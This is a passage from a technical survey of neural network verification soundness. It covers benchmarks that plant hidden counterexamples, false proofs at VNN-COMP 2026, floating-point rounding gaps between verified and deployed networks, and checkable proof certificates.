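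VNN-LIB 2.0 addresses this with a formal grammar and ready-made parsers for several programming languages. In 2026, however, Agate still used its own parser, which could not handle strict inequalities.

### SoundnessBench: planting counterexamples

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test verifiers without relying on other verifiers to find violations. The group, which includes developers of α,β-CROWN, trained networks to contain counterexamples known only to the testers. Any verifier that reports a proof for such a network is wrong.

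Hiding the counterexamples is the hard part. Most verifiers run a quick attack before they attempt a proof, and if the attack succeeds, the proof method is never tested. The network therefore has to be wrong at the planted point and right almost everywhere around it.

For each network, Zhou and colleagues generated 20 random inputs with random labels, and an input set around each input. In ten of the sets, they chose a point to become the counterexample. Each of its coordinates differs from the original input's by at least 98% of the allowed change, which puts the point close to a corner of the set. The other ten sets contain no such point, so developers cannot assume that every property is false.

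Training then pursues two goals at once. The first is to make the network choose the wrong label at the planted point. The loss for each planted point is

max(0, s − w + 0.01)

where s is the score of the correct label and w is the score of the wrong one. The loss reaches zero once the wrong label leads by 0.01. A standard loss would keep widening the lead, which makes the counterexample easier for attacks to find. On one type of network, the standard loss left an average of 0 to 1.2 of the ten counterexamples hidden, depending on the setting, compared with 5.8 to 10 for the capped version.

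The second goal is to resist attacks everywhere else. In each round of training, an attack searches for inputs that the network gets wrong, and the network learns to classify them correctly. But correcting the newest inputs tends to undo earlier corrections, especially when the two goals conflict. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained on the inputs from the last 300 rounds of attacks together. When they used only the latest round, no counterexample stayed hidden.

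After training, they attacked the networks again with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and with a second package of attacks. They discarded every planted counterexample that an attack found. This left 206 of the original 260, across 26 small networks with 10 to 75 inputs.

The hidden regions are tiny. In one network with 25 inputs, each allowed to change by up to 0.5, changing a planted counterexample by about 0.00026 was enough on average to restore the correct answer. A cube extending that far in each direction fills about one part in 10⁸² of the input set, so random sampling has almost no chance of finding it.

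### What the test found

Zhou and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou, with 100 seconds per question. Three of the four verifiers gave false proofs:

| Network | Hidden counterexamples | False proofs: α,β-CROWN | False proofs: NeuralSAT | False proofs: Marabou 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average pooling, 75 inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, 25 inputs | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
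| Tanh, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The figures for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT come from runs that split on nodes. When they split on inputs instead, α,β-CROWN gave 6 false proofs in the second row and NeuralSAT gave 3. None of the tools gave a false proof on the other 21 networks.

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from auto_LiRPA, the library they use to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a window over an image and replaces the values in the window with their average. The distance the window moves each time is called the stride, and the windows overlap if the stride is smaller than the window. The library was written as if the stride always equaled the window size. When the two differed, it computed bounds for a different layer from the one in the network and gave no warning.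 Its developers fixed the error with the help of the test cases, and both verifiers adopted the fix.

This case also shows why agreement between tools can be weak evidence. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT come from different universities and search in different ways, yet they made the same mistake on the same networks. Under the 2021 voting rules, each tool's wrong answer would have counted in favor of the other's.

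Finding no false proofs on SoundnessBench is weaker evidence about a verifier than finding one, because a verifier that times out cannot give a false proof. PyRAT gave no false proofs on the average-pooling networks, but it also proved none of their properties without planted counterexamples, so these results are little evidence of whether it handles average pooling correctly.

Zhou and colleagues measured the benchmark's sensitivity by deliberately putting bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. In one experiment, they made the tools' bounds too narrow. The first false proof appeared only when they had shrunk the bounds by 26% to 50%, depending on the network and tool. In another, they made the tools randomly discard some of the new cases during branch and bound, and the first false proof appeared when the tools discarded 38% to 45% of them.

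The second result probably reflects the time limit. A tool that discards 40% of the new cases still keeps an average of 1.2 for every case it splits. Unless the bounds close enough of these cases, the list keeps growing and the tool times out before it can produce a false proof. A bug that loses one case in a hundred would probably go unnoticed on these networks, although it could cause a false proof on an easier question.

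### Questions with known answers

SAT ReLU, the benchmark of 3-SAT puzzles described earlier, takes a different approach. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester designed it specifically to test verifiers for bugs. The puzzles have 2 to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. Half of them have a solution, so half of the networks have a violation. Each network has one hidden layer and two outputs. The first output reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The second is positive whenever an input is not exactly 0 or 1, which excludes such inputs as counterexamples. One function with this behaviour is

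x − max(0, 2x − 1)

which is 0 at x = 0 and at x = 1, and positive in between.

Unlike SoundnessBench, SAT ReLU supplies the right answer for true properties as well as false ones. But all its networks have the same simple structure, so it could not have exposed the errors in average pooling or transformers. In 2026, four tools (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Vibecheck and Bright) answered all 100 questions correctly.

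The provably robust networks of Troxell and colleagues mainly test for missed proofs and false alarms, but one of their methods also works for false proofs. It uses an optimisation program to calculate the smallest input change that alters the network's label. The network is robust if the allowed change is slightly below this value, and a violation exists if it is slightly above. When the allowed change is extremely close to the value, whether the test case is labelled correctly also depends on the precision of the optimisation program.

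When Troxell and colleagues set the allowed change to 99.9% of the critical value, several verifiers reported violations that did not exist, mainly because of numerical tolerances. When they set it above the critical value, they found a more serious bug, which they reported in May 2026. One popular verifier mishandled questions whose output conditions contain an "or" and claimed to have proved false properties.

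Such conditions are common. For a classifier with ten labels, a counterexample is an input for which at least one of the nine wrong labels scores higher than the correct one, so a proof has to rule out all nine. If a verifier overlooks even one, it can declare a vulnerable network robust. The verifier's developers worked with Troxell and colleagues to correct the bug.

### The penalties of 2026

Eight of the 13 tools in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 received penalties:

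| Tool | Penalties | Benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP, the rest on 16 others |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 2 on malbeware, 1 each on ACAS Xu and cersyve |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shift, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

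The competition's table of individual results marks false proofs and invalid counterexamples with the same red cross. Comparing the totals of different tools can still distinguish the two errors in some cases, because a false proof is possible only when the property is false. A tool penalized on a true property must therefore have reported a violation that does not exist.

Most of Agate's penalties are almost certainly for invalid counterexamples, given the bug mentioned earlier. The results fit this explanation, since Agate received no credit for violations in any benchmark, although even SuperSimple's basic attack found many. Agate also received a penalty on nn4sys, where α,β-CROWN proved every property.

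ACT's penalties are more mixed. In ACAS Xu, ACT received credit for 46 of the 47 violations, so at most one of its three penalties could concern a false property. At least two were almost certainly false alarms. On the distribution-shift benchmark, ACT proved all 64 true properties and found one of the eight violations, so its seven penalties must concern the other seven false properties. Each could be a false proof or a bad counterexample.

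The same comparison does not establish the cause of NeuralSAT's and nnenum's penalties on safeNLP, because the false properties each tool left unsolved could account for all of its penalties. The stricter 2026 rule on input constraints may explain some of these penalties. The totals alone are not enough to identify any penalty in the table as a false proof.

α,β-CROWN's only penalty came on a version of SoundnessBench that its own team had proposed. This version has 60 instances on two networks. SuperSimple's attack found no counterexamples there, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck 39. The competition did not use the planted answers for scoring, so even here it relied on rivals to expose false proofs.

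In the extended track, which covers less popular benchmarks, verifiers gave contradictory results and none lost points. One benchmark there, on adaptive cruise control, has 50 instances. α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, and Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 violations. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, the organisers must have accepted opposite answers on at least one instance, probably because of the new tolerance rule for counterexamples.

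### ACT's 200 proofs

ACT's 200 unrefuted proofs on the vision transformers in 2026 look much like Marabou's in 2023. The next highest counts were α,β-CROWN's 123, Vibecheck's 111 and PyRAT's 70. The benchmark's creators had removed the images with easily found violations, so one would expect no refutation whether or not ACT's proofs are sound.

There is reason to doubt ACT's apparent large lead on transformers, because it was much weaker than α,β-CROWN on other image classifiers, with 35 proofs against 127 on CIFAR-100, and it proved only one of the 50 true properties in SAT ReLU. But a method that happens to suit softmax could produce this pattern, and ACT has a safeguard that many tools lack. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether the values at each stage lie within its computed bounds. A value outside them proves that the bounds are wrong, but the check can miss a mistake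 if no sample exposes it.

A direct test would be to run ACT on the two transformers from the original SoundnessBench, which contain 20 hidden counterexamples. ACT was not entered in the competition's version of that benchmark, which has no transformers anyway. Until somebody runs that test or ACT produces proofs that another program can check, the 77 properties that ACT reported as proved but α,β-CROWN did not are best treated as open, unless another tool has proved them.

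### Vibecheck, a verifier written with AI

Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, received no penalties. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The tool combines most of the techniques covered so far, including adjustable slopes, linear programs and branch and bound on graphics processors.

Vibecheck shows that researchers working with an AI agent can quickly build a verifier that outperforms established ones such as PyRAT and NNV. Its 1,161 counterexamples are reliable because the organisers checked each one by running the network. Its 1,947 proofs also look credible. It did not claim more proofs than α,β-CROWN on any of the 24 benchmarks, so its results contain no suspicious totals like those of Marabou and ACT.

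But Vibecheck's lack of penalties is much weaker evidence of soundness than its 3,108 correct answers would suggest. A verifier can give a false proof only if the property is false and its own search has missed the violation. Comparing Vibecheck's totals with α,β-CROWN's shows at least 22 such cases: 14 on traffic signs, 6 on SoundnessBench and 2 on malbeware. Vibecheck gave no false proofs in these cases. Even if the 22 were a random sample of hard cases, that record would be compatible with a false proof in about one such case in eight.

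This limitation applies equally to handwritten tools. PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v also finished without penalties. The average-pooling error persisted in a library that experts had developed for years. For Vibecheck and the others, the competition is good evidence of performance but only modest evidence of soundness.

### Types of error

The known mistakes arise at different points between the question and the verdict:

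| Cause | What goes wrong | Example | Typical result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parser | The tool reads a different question from the one in the file | NeuralSAT in 2023, according to the competition report | Either kind of wrong answer |
| Solver | An outside program gives a wrong answer, or the verifier uses it incorrectly | Marabou with Gurobi | False proof |
| Unsupported case | The tool continues although the network breaks one of its assumptions | Average pooling in auto_LiRPA | False proof |
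| Bound formula | The computed limits exclude values that the network can produce | The bugs that Zhou and colleagues inserted on purpose | False proof |
| Witness handling | The tool damages a counterexample before submitting it | Agate in 2026 | Rejected counterexample |

The categories overlap. The average-pooling error was an unsupported case that led to wrong bounds, and the bug with "or" conditions could belong under parsing or under the logic that follows it.

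Unsupported cases are the simplest to fix. The verifier should check every assumption and return "unknown" if one fails. ACT compares bounds with sample runs, which can catch wrong formulas but not a misread question, because the bounds may be correct for the network while the verifier compares them with the wrong limit. Someone has to check separately that the tool's version of the question matches the user's. Even a verifier with none of these bugs can give a false proof if it ignores rounding errors.

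## The gap between the verified network and the deployed one

Most verifiers analyse a network that computes with real numbers, but the deployed network runs on hardware that keeps a limited number of digits and rounds the result of almost every operation. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the tools that assume real arithmetic both for the network and for their own calculations. Whether a proof about the real-number network also holds for the deployed one depends on how far rounding can move the outputs.

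### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. The 64-bit format has 53 binary digits, so it can hold every whole number up to 2⁵³, but just above that only every second one. The number 2⁵³ + 1 lies halfway between two numbers that the format can hold, and the standard rule rounds it to 2⁵³. The sum of 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ therefore depends on the order of the additions:

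(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0
(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

Changing the precision also changes the result. With 64 binary digits instead of 53, both orders give 1. The 32-bit format, which most networks use, has only 24 digits, so (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

A single node in a network may add up thousands of products. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX, the usual file format for trained networks, does not record the order of these additions. The software that runs the network chooses an algorithm for speed and may merge layers, and parallel processors can add partial sums in varying orders. The same file can therefore give slightly different outputs on two machines, or in two runs on one machine.

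Rounding can also break a property that holds for the exact formula. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|). Its exact value never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

### Rounding in the verifier and in the network

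Rounding errors in a verifier's own calculations can cause a false proof. If the exact upper bound on an output is 0.6000001 and the verifier rounds it to 0.6, it may wrongly prove "y ≤ 0.6". The standard remedy is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. For (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ in double precision, the verifier first gets the interval from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 2 and then the interval from 0 to 2, which contains the exact answer, 1. PyRAT uses outward rounding.

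Rounding in the deployed network is a separate problem, because the exact answer may not be the one that the network computes. Szász and colleagues, whose definition of soundness appeared at the start, distinguish two guarantees:

- Theoretical soundness: the verifier's bounds contain the exact real-number output, even though the verifier itself computes with rounded numbers.
- Practical soundness: the bounds contain the output that the deployed network actually computes, even if its environment varies from run to run.

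They proved that interval analysis and its variants, the usual route to theoretical soundness, do not guarantee practical soundness. The sum above shows how a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. A verifier that calculates (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 never needs to round, so its lower and upper bounds are both 1, which is correct for the exact sum. But a network that adds the same numbers in the other order outputs 0. If the property requires an output of at least 0.5, the verifier proves it even though the running network violates it. Outward rounding doesn't help because the verifier's calculation involves no rounding.

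In a deterministic environment, the order and precision of arithmetic operations are fixed. A verifier that uses the same order and precision, with outward rounding, obtains bounds that contain the network's computed output, because rounding to the nearest number always gives a result between those of rounding down and rounding up, inclusive. If the order can vary, the bounds have to cover every order, and even ten numbers can be added two at a time in 34,459,425 ways. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness takes far more computation than theoretical soundness, so practical soundness is much more realistic where engineers can fix the environment.

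### Guarantees that failed

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory, on two image classifiers trained to resist attacks. They chose 64 inputs that MIPVerify declared robust by a very small margin. For each input, they searched the allowed changes for an image that the running network classified differently. They did this with each of five implementations of convolution, the main operation in many image classifiers, and found such an image in 82 of 320 cases. The fastest algorithm, Winograd convolution, has larger rounding errors than the others and accounted for 32 of the 82.

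CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the 32 versions close to the limit. Because its bounds are loose, it returned "unknown" where MIPVerify gave proofs that rounding could overturn. Loose bounds are not a reliable protection, since Jia and Rinard also produced a network for which CROWN's guarantee failed.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues designed networks that MIPVerify certified as robust but that were not robust when run. They argue that the difference between modelled and actual behaviour can be arbitrarily large. Szász and colleagues later produced networks whose behaviour depends on the deployment environment, such as the order or precision of its operations. They tested several well-known verifiers, and all gave guarantees that failed.

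These results matter most when somebody uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier. Murray tested this threat on a robustness verifier that computes with exact fractions, which removes rounding from its own calculations. Murray altered the weights of an MNIST classifier, and its accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%. The verifier still declared 9,549 of 10,000 test images robust, but a search found counterexamples for 24 of them. Altered versions of two other classifiers had at least 204 and 370 such failures.

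### The size of the errors in ordinary use

Murray ran the same search on the three unaltered classifiers and found no failures at the usual sizes of input change. Failures appeared only when Murray looked for inputs very close to a boundary between labels and made the allowed change extremely small:

| Arithmetic in the running network | Allowed change at which proofs failed |
| --- | --- |
| 16-bit | 0.0004 to 0.009 |
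| 32-bit | 0.00000004 to 0.000002 |
| 64-bit | less than 0.00000000000001 |

For these classifiers, the allowed change to an image is usually between 0.141 and 0.3, measured as total distance from the original. The failures therefore matter little in practice at 32 bits, but the safety factor is much smaller at 16 bits, where a proof about real numbers may not carry over to the deployed network.

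Manino and colleagues found similar evidence when they translated VNN-COMP problems, including their networks, into C code. Verifiers had found 208 violated properties in these problems, and the known counterexamples still worked in the C versions for 206 of them. The competition's tolerance rules deal with counterexamples that narrowly fail in this way.

This is reassuring for ordinary networks whose outputs stay well away from the limit. In the worked example, "y ≤ 0.6" holds with a margin of 0.1, and rounding a number near 0.6 to 32 bits changes it by at most 0.00000003. But a verifier that assumes real arithmetic doesn't check that rounding errors are small, so it can't distinguish an ordinary network from one that somebody has altered.

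Some published differences between platforms are much larger, but they have other causes too. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 2.9% difference in accuracy when researchers repeated a training run on different platforms, and a 6% difference for an image-recognition pipeline that included camera noise and image processing. Neither figure measures how rounding affects one trained network on one fixed input, because retraining produces a different network and a different camera produces different inputs. The 6% difference does suggest that the steps before the network can matter more than rounding inside it.

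### Verifying the C code

Another approach is to verify the program that will run, using tools for ordinary software. These tools model floating-point numbers bit by bit, so in principle their verdicts apply to the deployed code. Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0 to test how well this works. The benchmark has 912 instances, all in C, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The expected answer is "true" for 450 instances and "false" for 462, although 125 of the "true" answers rely on verifiers that assume real arithmetic.

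Eight software verifiers had 900 seconds of processor time per instance:

| Tool | Correct | False alarms | False proofs | Inconclusive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

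Of the 7,296 runs, 86% were inconclusive, 11% were correct and 3% were wrong. Of the definite verdicts, 22% were wrong, nearly all of them false alarms. The only false proofs were ten from PeSCo, all on networks built from logic puzzles.

CBMC gave the most correct answers but also the most wrong ones, with 121 "unsafe" verdicts on properties that hold. Most of these seem to come from mathematical functions such as the exponential. CBMC has no exact model of these functions, so it lets them return almost any number and reports a violation if any of those numbers would break the property. When Manino and colleagues supplied a standard library's C code for the functions, CBMC's false alarms fell to 25, while its correct answers fell only from 371 to 354. This is not a general solution, because the same change raised PeSCo's false proofs from 10 to 27.

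ESBMC made no mistakes, but all the paper's authors help develop it, and its results vary more between versions than the table suggests. On the same benchmark, the 2022 and 2023 versions gave 234 and 210 false proofs because of a bug in a general proof technique, which nobody noticed until an earlier edition of the benchmark exposed it. The 2025 version gave ten false proofs, and the 2026 version gave none but answered only 114 instances correctly.

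The main obstacle is scale. The benchmark includes 331 instances from VNN-COMP, on networks with at most a few hundred neurons. CBMC solved 80 of them, and the other seven tools solved none. Engineers can therefore use either a neural network verifier that handles large networks but does not model rounding, or a software verifier that models rounding but rarely finishes unless the network is very small.

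### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is a safety margin. An engineer could prove robustness for changes of up to 0.1 and claim it only for changes of up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing without a proof that the margin is large enough to cover rounding error.

Murray's method calculates the margin it needs. It relies on a number L that limits how fast the exact gap between two labels' scores can change as the input moves. The network is robust to changes of size ε if, for every competing label,

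m > Lε + E₀ + E

Here m is the predicted label's lead over its competitor, as the deployed network computes it for the original image. E₀ bounds the rounding error in that lead at the original image, and E bounds it at every other allowed input. The exact lead at the original image is therefore at least m − E₀. Moving to another allowed input lowers the exact lead by at most Lε, and rounding lowers the computed lead there by at most a further E.

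The price is a larger number of "unknown" verdicts. The table gives the share of test inputs that the method proved robust in 32-bit arithmetic:

| Data | Ignoring the network's rounding | Including it | Including it, with extra measurements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (digits) | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (letters and digits) | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
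| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

The extra measurements come from running the same network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment to see how large its rounding errors are. Even with these measurements, the share of properties proved on CIFAR-10 falls by 13 percentage points. Most of the properties that lost their proofs are probably true, since Murray's search found no failures for changes of this size. The method proved nothing at 16 bits.

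Outward rounding can also account for the network's rounding errors if the verifier widens its bounds at every multiplication and addition, but the widening accumulates. Murray tested GPUPoly, a graphics-processor version of DeepPoly that widens its bounds this way. In its 32-bit mode, the share of images both proved robust and correctly classified fell from 97.1% to 90.5% on MNIST, and to 0.02% or less on four other networks. In 64-bit mode the share did not fall, but that result applies only to a network that also runs in 64-bit arithmetic. Switching to Winograd convolution or lower precision could invalidate these proofs.

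A fixed execution order removes variation between runs and gives the verifier a definite program to analyse, but the verifier still has to account for the program's rounding. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check network outputs within tolerances, notes that software for exactly reproducible runs is significantly slower and harder to engineer. These drawbacks should matter less on a small dedicated processor than on a graphics processor that relies on parallel sums.

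Quantised networks replace floating-point numbers with integers or other evenly spaced values. Integer addition gives the same result in any order, provided that no number grows too large for its format. Jia and Rinard describe a version that tolerates some floating-point error. If every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁, every exact product or sum of products is a multiple of s₀s₁. Let E now be the largest error that any implementation can make. If

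s₀s₁ > 2E

then the error is always less than half a step, and rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result.

Verifiers can analyse quantised networks exactly. Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, translate the integer operations, bit for bit, into an optimisation problem. Their method solved more questions than earlier bit-level methods on most benchmarks, and took about a tenth of the time on questions both could solve. But quantisation changes the network's function and may reduce its accuracy. A proof about the original network doesn't cover the quantised one, so engineers have to verify the quantised version they will deploy.

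## Proof certificates and verified verifiers

A user can check a "violated" verdict by running its counterexample, but a "proved" verdict normally comes with no such evidence. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extends the verifier Marabou to produce a certificate, a record of the proof that a much simpler program can check. The witnesses in SV-COMP, a software verification competition, serve the same purpose for ordinary programs.

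Certificates for "proved" verdicts can be far larger than counterexamples, and there is a theoretical reason to expect this. Deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete, so every "violated" answer has a short proof. If every "proved" answer had one too, NP would equal coNP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have short proofs, and few computer scientists expect that.

### A certificate worked by hand

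A proof found by branch and bound is a tree. Each branching point splits on one ReLU, and each leaf is a case in which the linear constraints contradict each other.

The evidence at a leaf comes from Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities. If a set of inequalities has no solution, one can multiply each by some non-negative number and add the results to get an impossible statement, such as 0 ≤ −1. The list of multipliers is a Farkas certificate. Finding the multipliers means solving a linear program, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

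In the worked example, y = h₁ − 2h₂ and the property is "y ≤ 0.6". Suppose the verifier splits on the sign of x. If x is at least 0, then h₁ = x, and a counterexample would have to satisfy all of these:

−h₂ ≤ 0
x − h₂ ≤ 0.5
y − x + 2h₂ ≤ 0
−y < −0.6

The first two lines are the bounds h₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ x − 0.5. The third follows from the formula for y, and the fourth is the violation. Adding the first two lines gives x − 2h₂ ≤ 0.5, so y is at most 0.5. Adding all four, each with multiplier 1, cancels every variable and leaves 0 < −0.1, which is impossible.

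If x ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and the third line becomes y + 2h₂ ≤ 0. The multipliers 2, 0, 1 and 1 give the contradiction 0 < −0.6. The two leaves together prove the property.

Without the split, no multipliers would work, because the triangle relaxation still allows y to reach 0.75, and inequalities that have a solution never add up to a contradiction.

Now suppose a faulty verifier reports a proof of "y ≤ 0.4". With −0.4 in the last line, the same four multipliers give 0 < 0.1, which is true and therefore not a contradiction. No other multipliers can produce a contradiction, because x = 0.5 is a real counterexample. A correct checker will therefore reject any certificate for this claim.

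### What Marabou records

Marabou may tighten the limits on its variables thousands of times while it works on a case. Storing a separate justification for each step would take too much memory. Isac and colleagues instead keep two lists of multipliers per variable, one for its current lower limit and one for its upper limit. They update a list whenever its limit changes, so that the limit can always be derived directly from the constraints of the case using that list.

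Some deductions depend on the ReLU, so multipliers alone cannot prove them. For example, if a node's input cannot exceed 0, its output must be 0. The certificate records each of these deductions as a lemma, which contains multipliers that prove the premise and identifies the rule applied. The rule must come from a fixed list built into the checker.

The checker first confirms that the tree starts from the user's question. At each branching point, it confirms that the branches are the two states of a ReLU in the network. It then checks the lemmas and does the arithmetic at each leaf. A verifier that lost a case during branch and bound, like those Zhou and colleagues sabotaged, would produce a tree with a missing branch.

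Isac and colleagues tested this on 180 ACAS Xu questions, and Marabou answered "proved" on 113 of them. The certificates had over 1.46 million leaves in total, and the check failed on 77 leaves from 16 questions. A slower solver, cvc5, then showed that all 77 were contradictory, taking less than 20 seconds for each. Marabou's verdicts were right, and the checks probably failed because rounding had spoiled some of its multipliers.

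Recording the proofs added an average of 5.7% to the running time, and checking them took about a third as long as finding them. The true overhead is probably higher, because the experiments ran without the bound-tightening methods that did not yet support proofs. Marabou also simplifies each question before it starts recording, and the certificate doesn't cover that step.

### Making proofs smaller

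Many recorded lemmas are unnecessary. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) remove them by working backwards from each leaf and keeping only the lemmas used to derive the contradiction. They also remove a lemma that was used if the contradiction still holds without it. In the second leaf above, the sum was −0.6, so removing a lemma that lowered it by only 0.2 would still leave it negative.

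The table gives averages for one version of this method. Proof size is the number of lists of multipliers:

| Benchmark | Proof size before | Proof size after | Checking time before | Checking time after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66 s | 7.8 s |
| cersyve (control) | 163,592 | 51,284 | 14 s | 2.6 s |
| CORA (digits) | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |
| MaxLeaky (wine types) | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |
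| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.3 s | 0.1 s |
| safeNLP | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |

These averages cover only questions that every version solved, so they probably leave out the largest proofs. For CORA, checking the unminimised proofs took longer than verification, which averaged 1,278 seconds. Minimisation increased verification time by up to 24%.

The memory savings may matter more. On ACAS Xu, the original version ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory on 57 of 180 questions. With the backward analysis alone, memory never ran out, and the number of "proved" verdicts rose from 82 to 107.

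Another way to shrink a proof is to shrink the network first. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a certificate in two parts. One part proves the property for a smaller, abstract network, and the other proves that the abstract network's outputs include all those of the original. In the worked example, one could remove h₂ and replace −2h₂ with its interval, from −1 to 0. The smaller network is precise enough to prove "y ≤ 1" but not "y ≤ 0.6", so the method would have to put h₂ back to prove the tighter bound. Elboher and colleagues describe this as work in progress and leave the evaluation for later.

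### Exact arithmetic and independent checkers

Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou and, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, uses floating-point arithmetic. Rounding could therefore lead it to accept a bad leaf.

Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, avoids this by writing certificates as exact fractions. The checker confirms that no multiplier is negative, that the variables cancel exactly and that the remaining constant is negative. Gokavarapu also proves that any contradiction among inequalities in d variables can be shown with at most d + 1 of them. The first leaf above has three variables (x, h₂ and y) and uses four inequalities. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the computation needed for such a check grows only in proportion to the number of non-zero coefficients and the length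 of the fractions. That paper makes no performance claims, so it doesn't show how long the fractions become on real networks.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, do report measurements. Their verifier, PICID, combines Marabou with a solver for logic puzzles and writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers such as cvc5. An existing program called Carcara, which other researchers wrote and which uses exact arithmetic, then checks them. These are the results for the parallel version of PICID:

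| Benchmark | Questions | "Proved" verdicts | Proof passed | Proof incomplete or invalid | Check ran out of time or memory | No proof written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 110 | 98 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| cersyve | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 263 | 216 | 0 | 1 | 46 |
| MNIST (digits) | 540 | 215 | 207 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Isac and colleagues write that PICID generated valid proofs in more than 99% of cases. That is true of the checks that finished, where 527 of 532 proofs passed. But PICID gave 598 "proved" verdicts, and 88% of those had a fully checked proof. The 54 verdicts without a proof came from preprocessing, which PICID's proofs don't cover.

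In the cersyve results, PICID wrongly answered "proved" on a question for which Marabou found a counterexample. PICID tests the multipliers before it writes a leaf, and if they fail, it writes a "hole", a step marked as unproved. The proof for this question had holes, which showed where the error could be, but the verdict alone gave no warning of them.

### Leaving more work to the checker

*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) uses a proof format that leaves out the multipliers. A proof lists only the leaves, each as a set of ReLUs fixed as active or inactive. The checker rebuilds the constraints for each leaf and uses the optimiser Gurobi to check whether they have a solution.

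This makes certificates easy for a verifier to write, because any tool that splits on nodes already has the list. Duong and colleagues adapted α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to produce them. They ran NeuralSAT on 400 true properties of 16 networks with up to 1.7 million parameters, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for verification and checking together. The checker confirmed 363 proofs, compared with 70 for Marabou and its own checker.

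The verifier NeuralSAT produced proofs with an average of 95 leaves, compared with 230 for α,β-CROWN, but NeuralSAT's leaves were harder to check because they left more ReLUs unfixed.

The simpler format requires the user to trust Gurobi. The checker has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for each of the two verifiers, but Gurobi is a large program that rounds its numbers. A checker that relies on Gurobi's answers could go wrong as Marabou did on the vision transformers. Duong and colleagues suggest using several solvers as a safeguard. A Farkas certificate is stronger evidence because the checker doesn't have to solve anything.

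### Checkers with their own proofs

A checker can have bugs too. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, gives two conditions for certificates to be worthwhile: the checker must be much simpler than the verifier, and there must be strong guarantees that its code is correct. Marabou's C++ checker met only the first condition.

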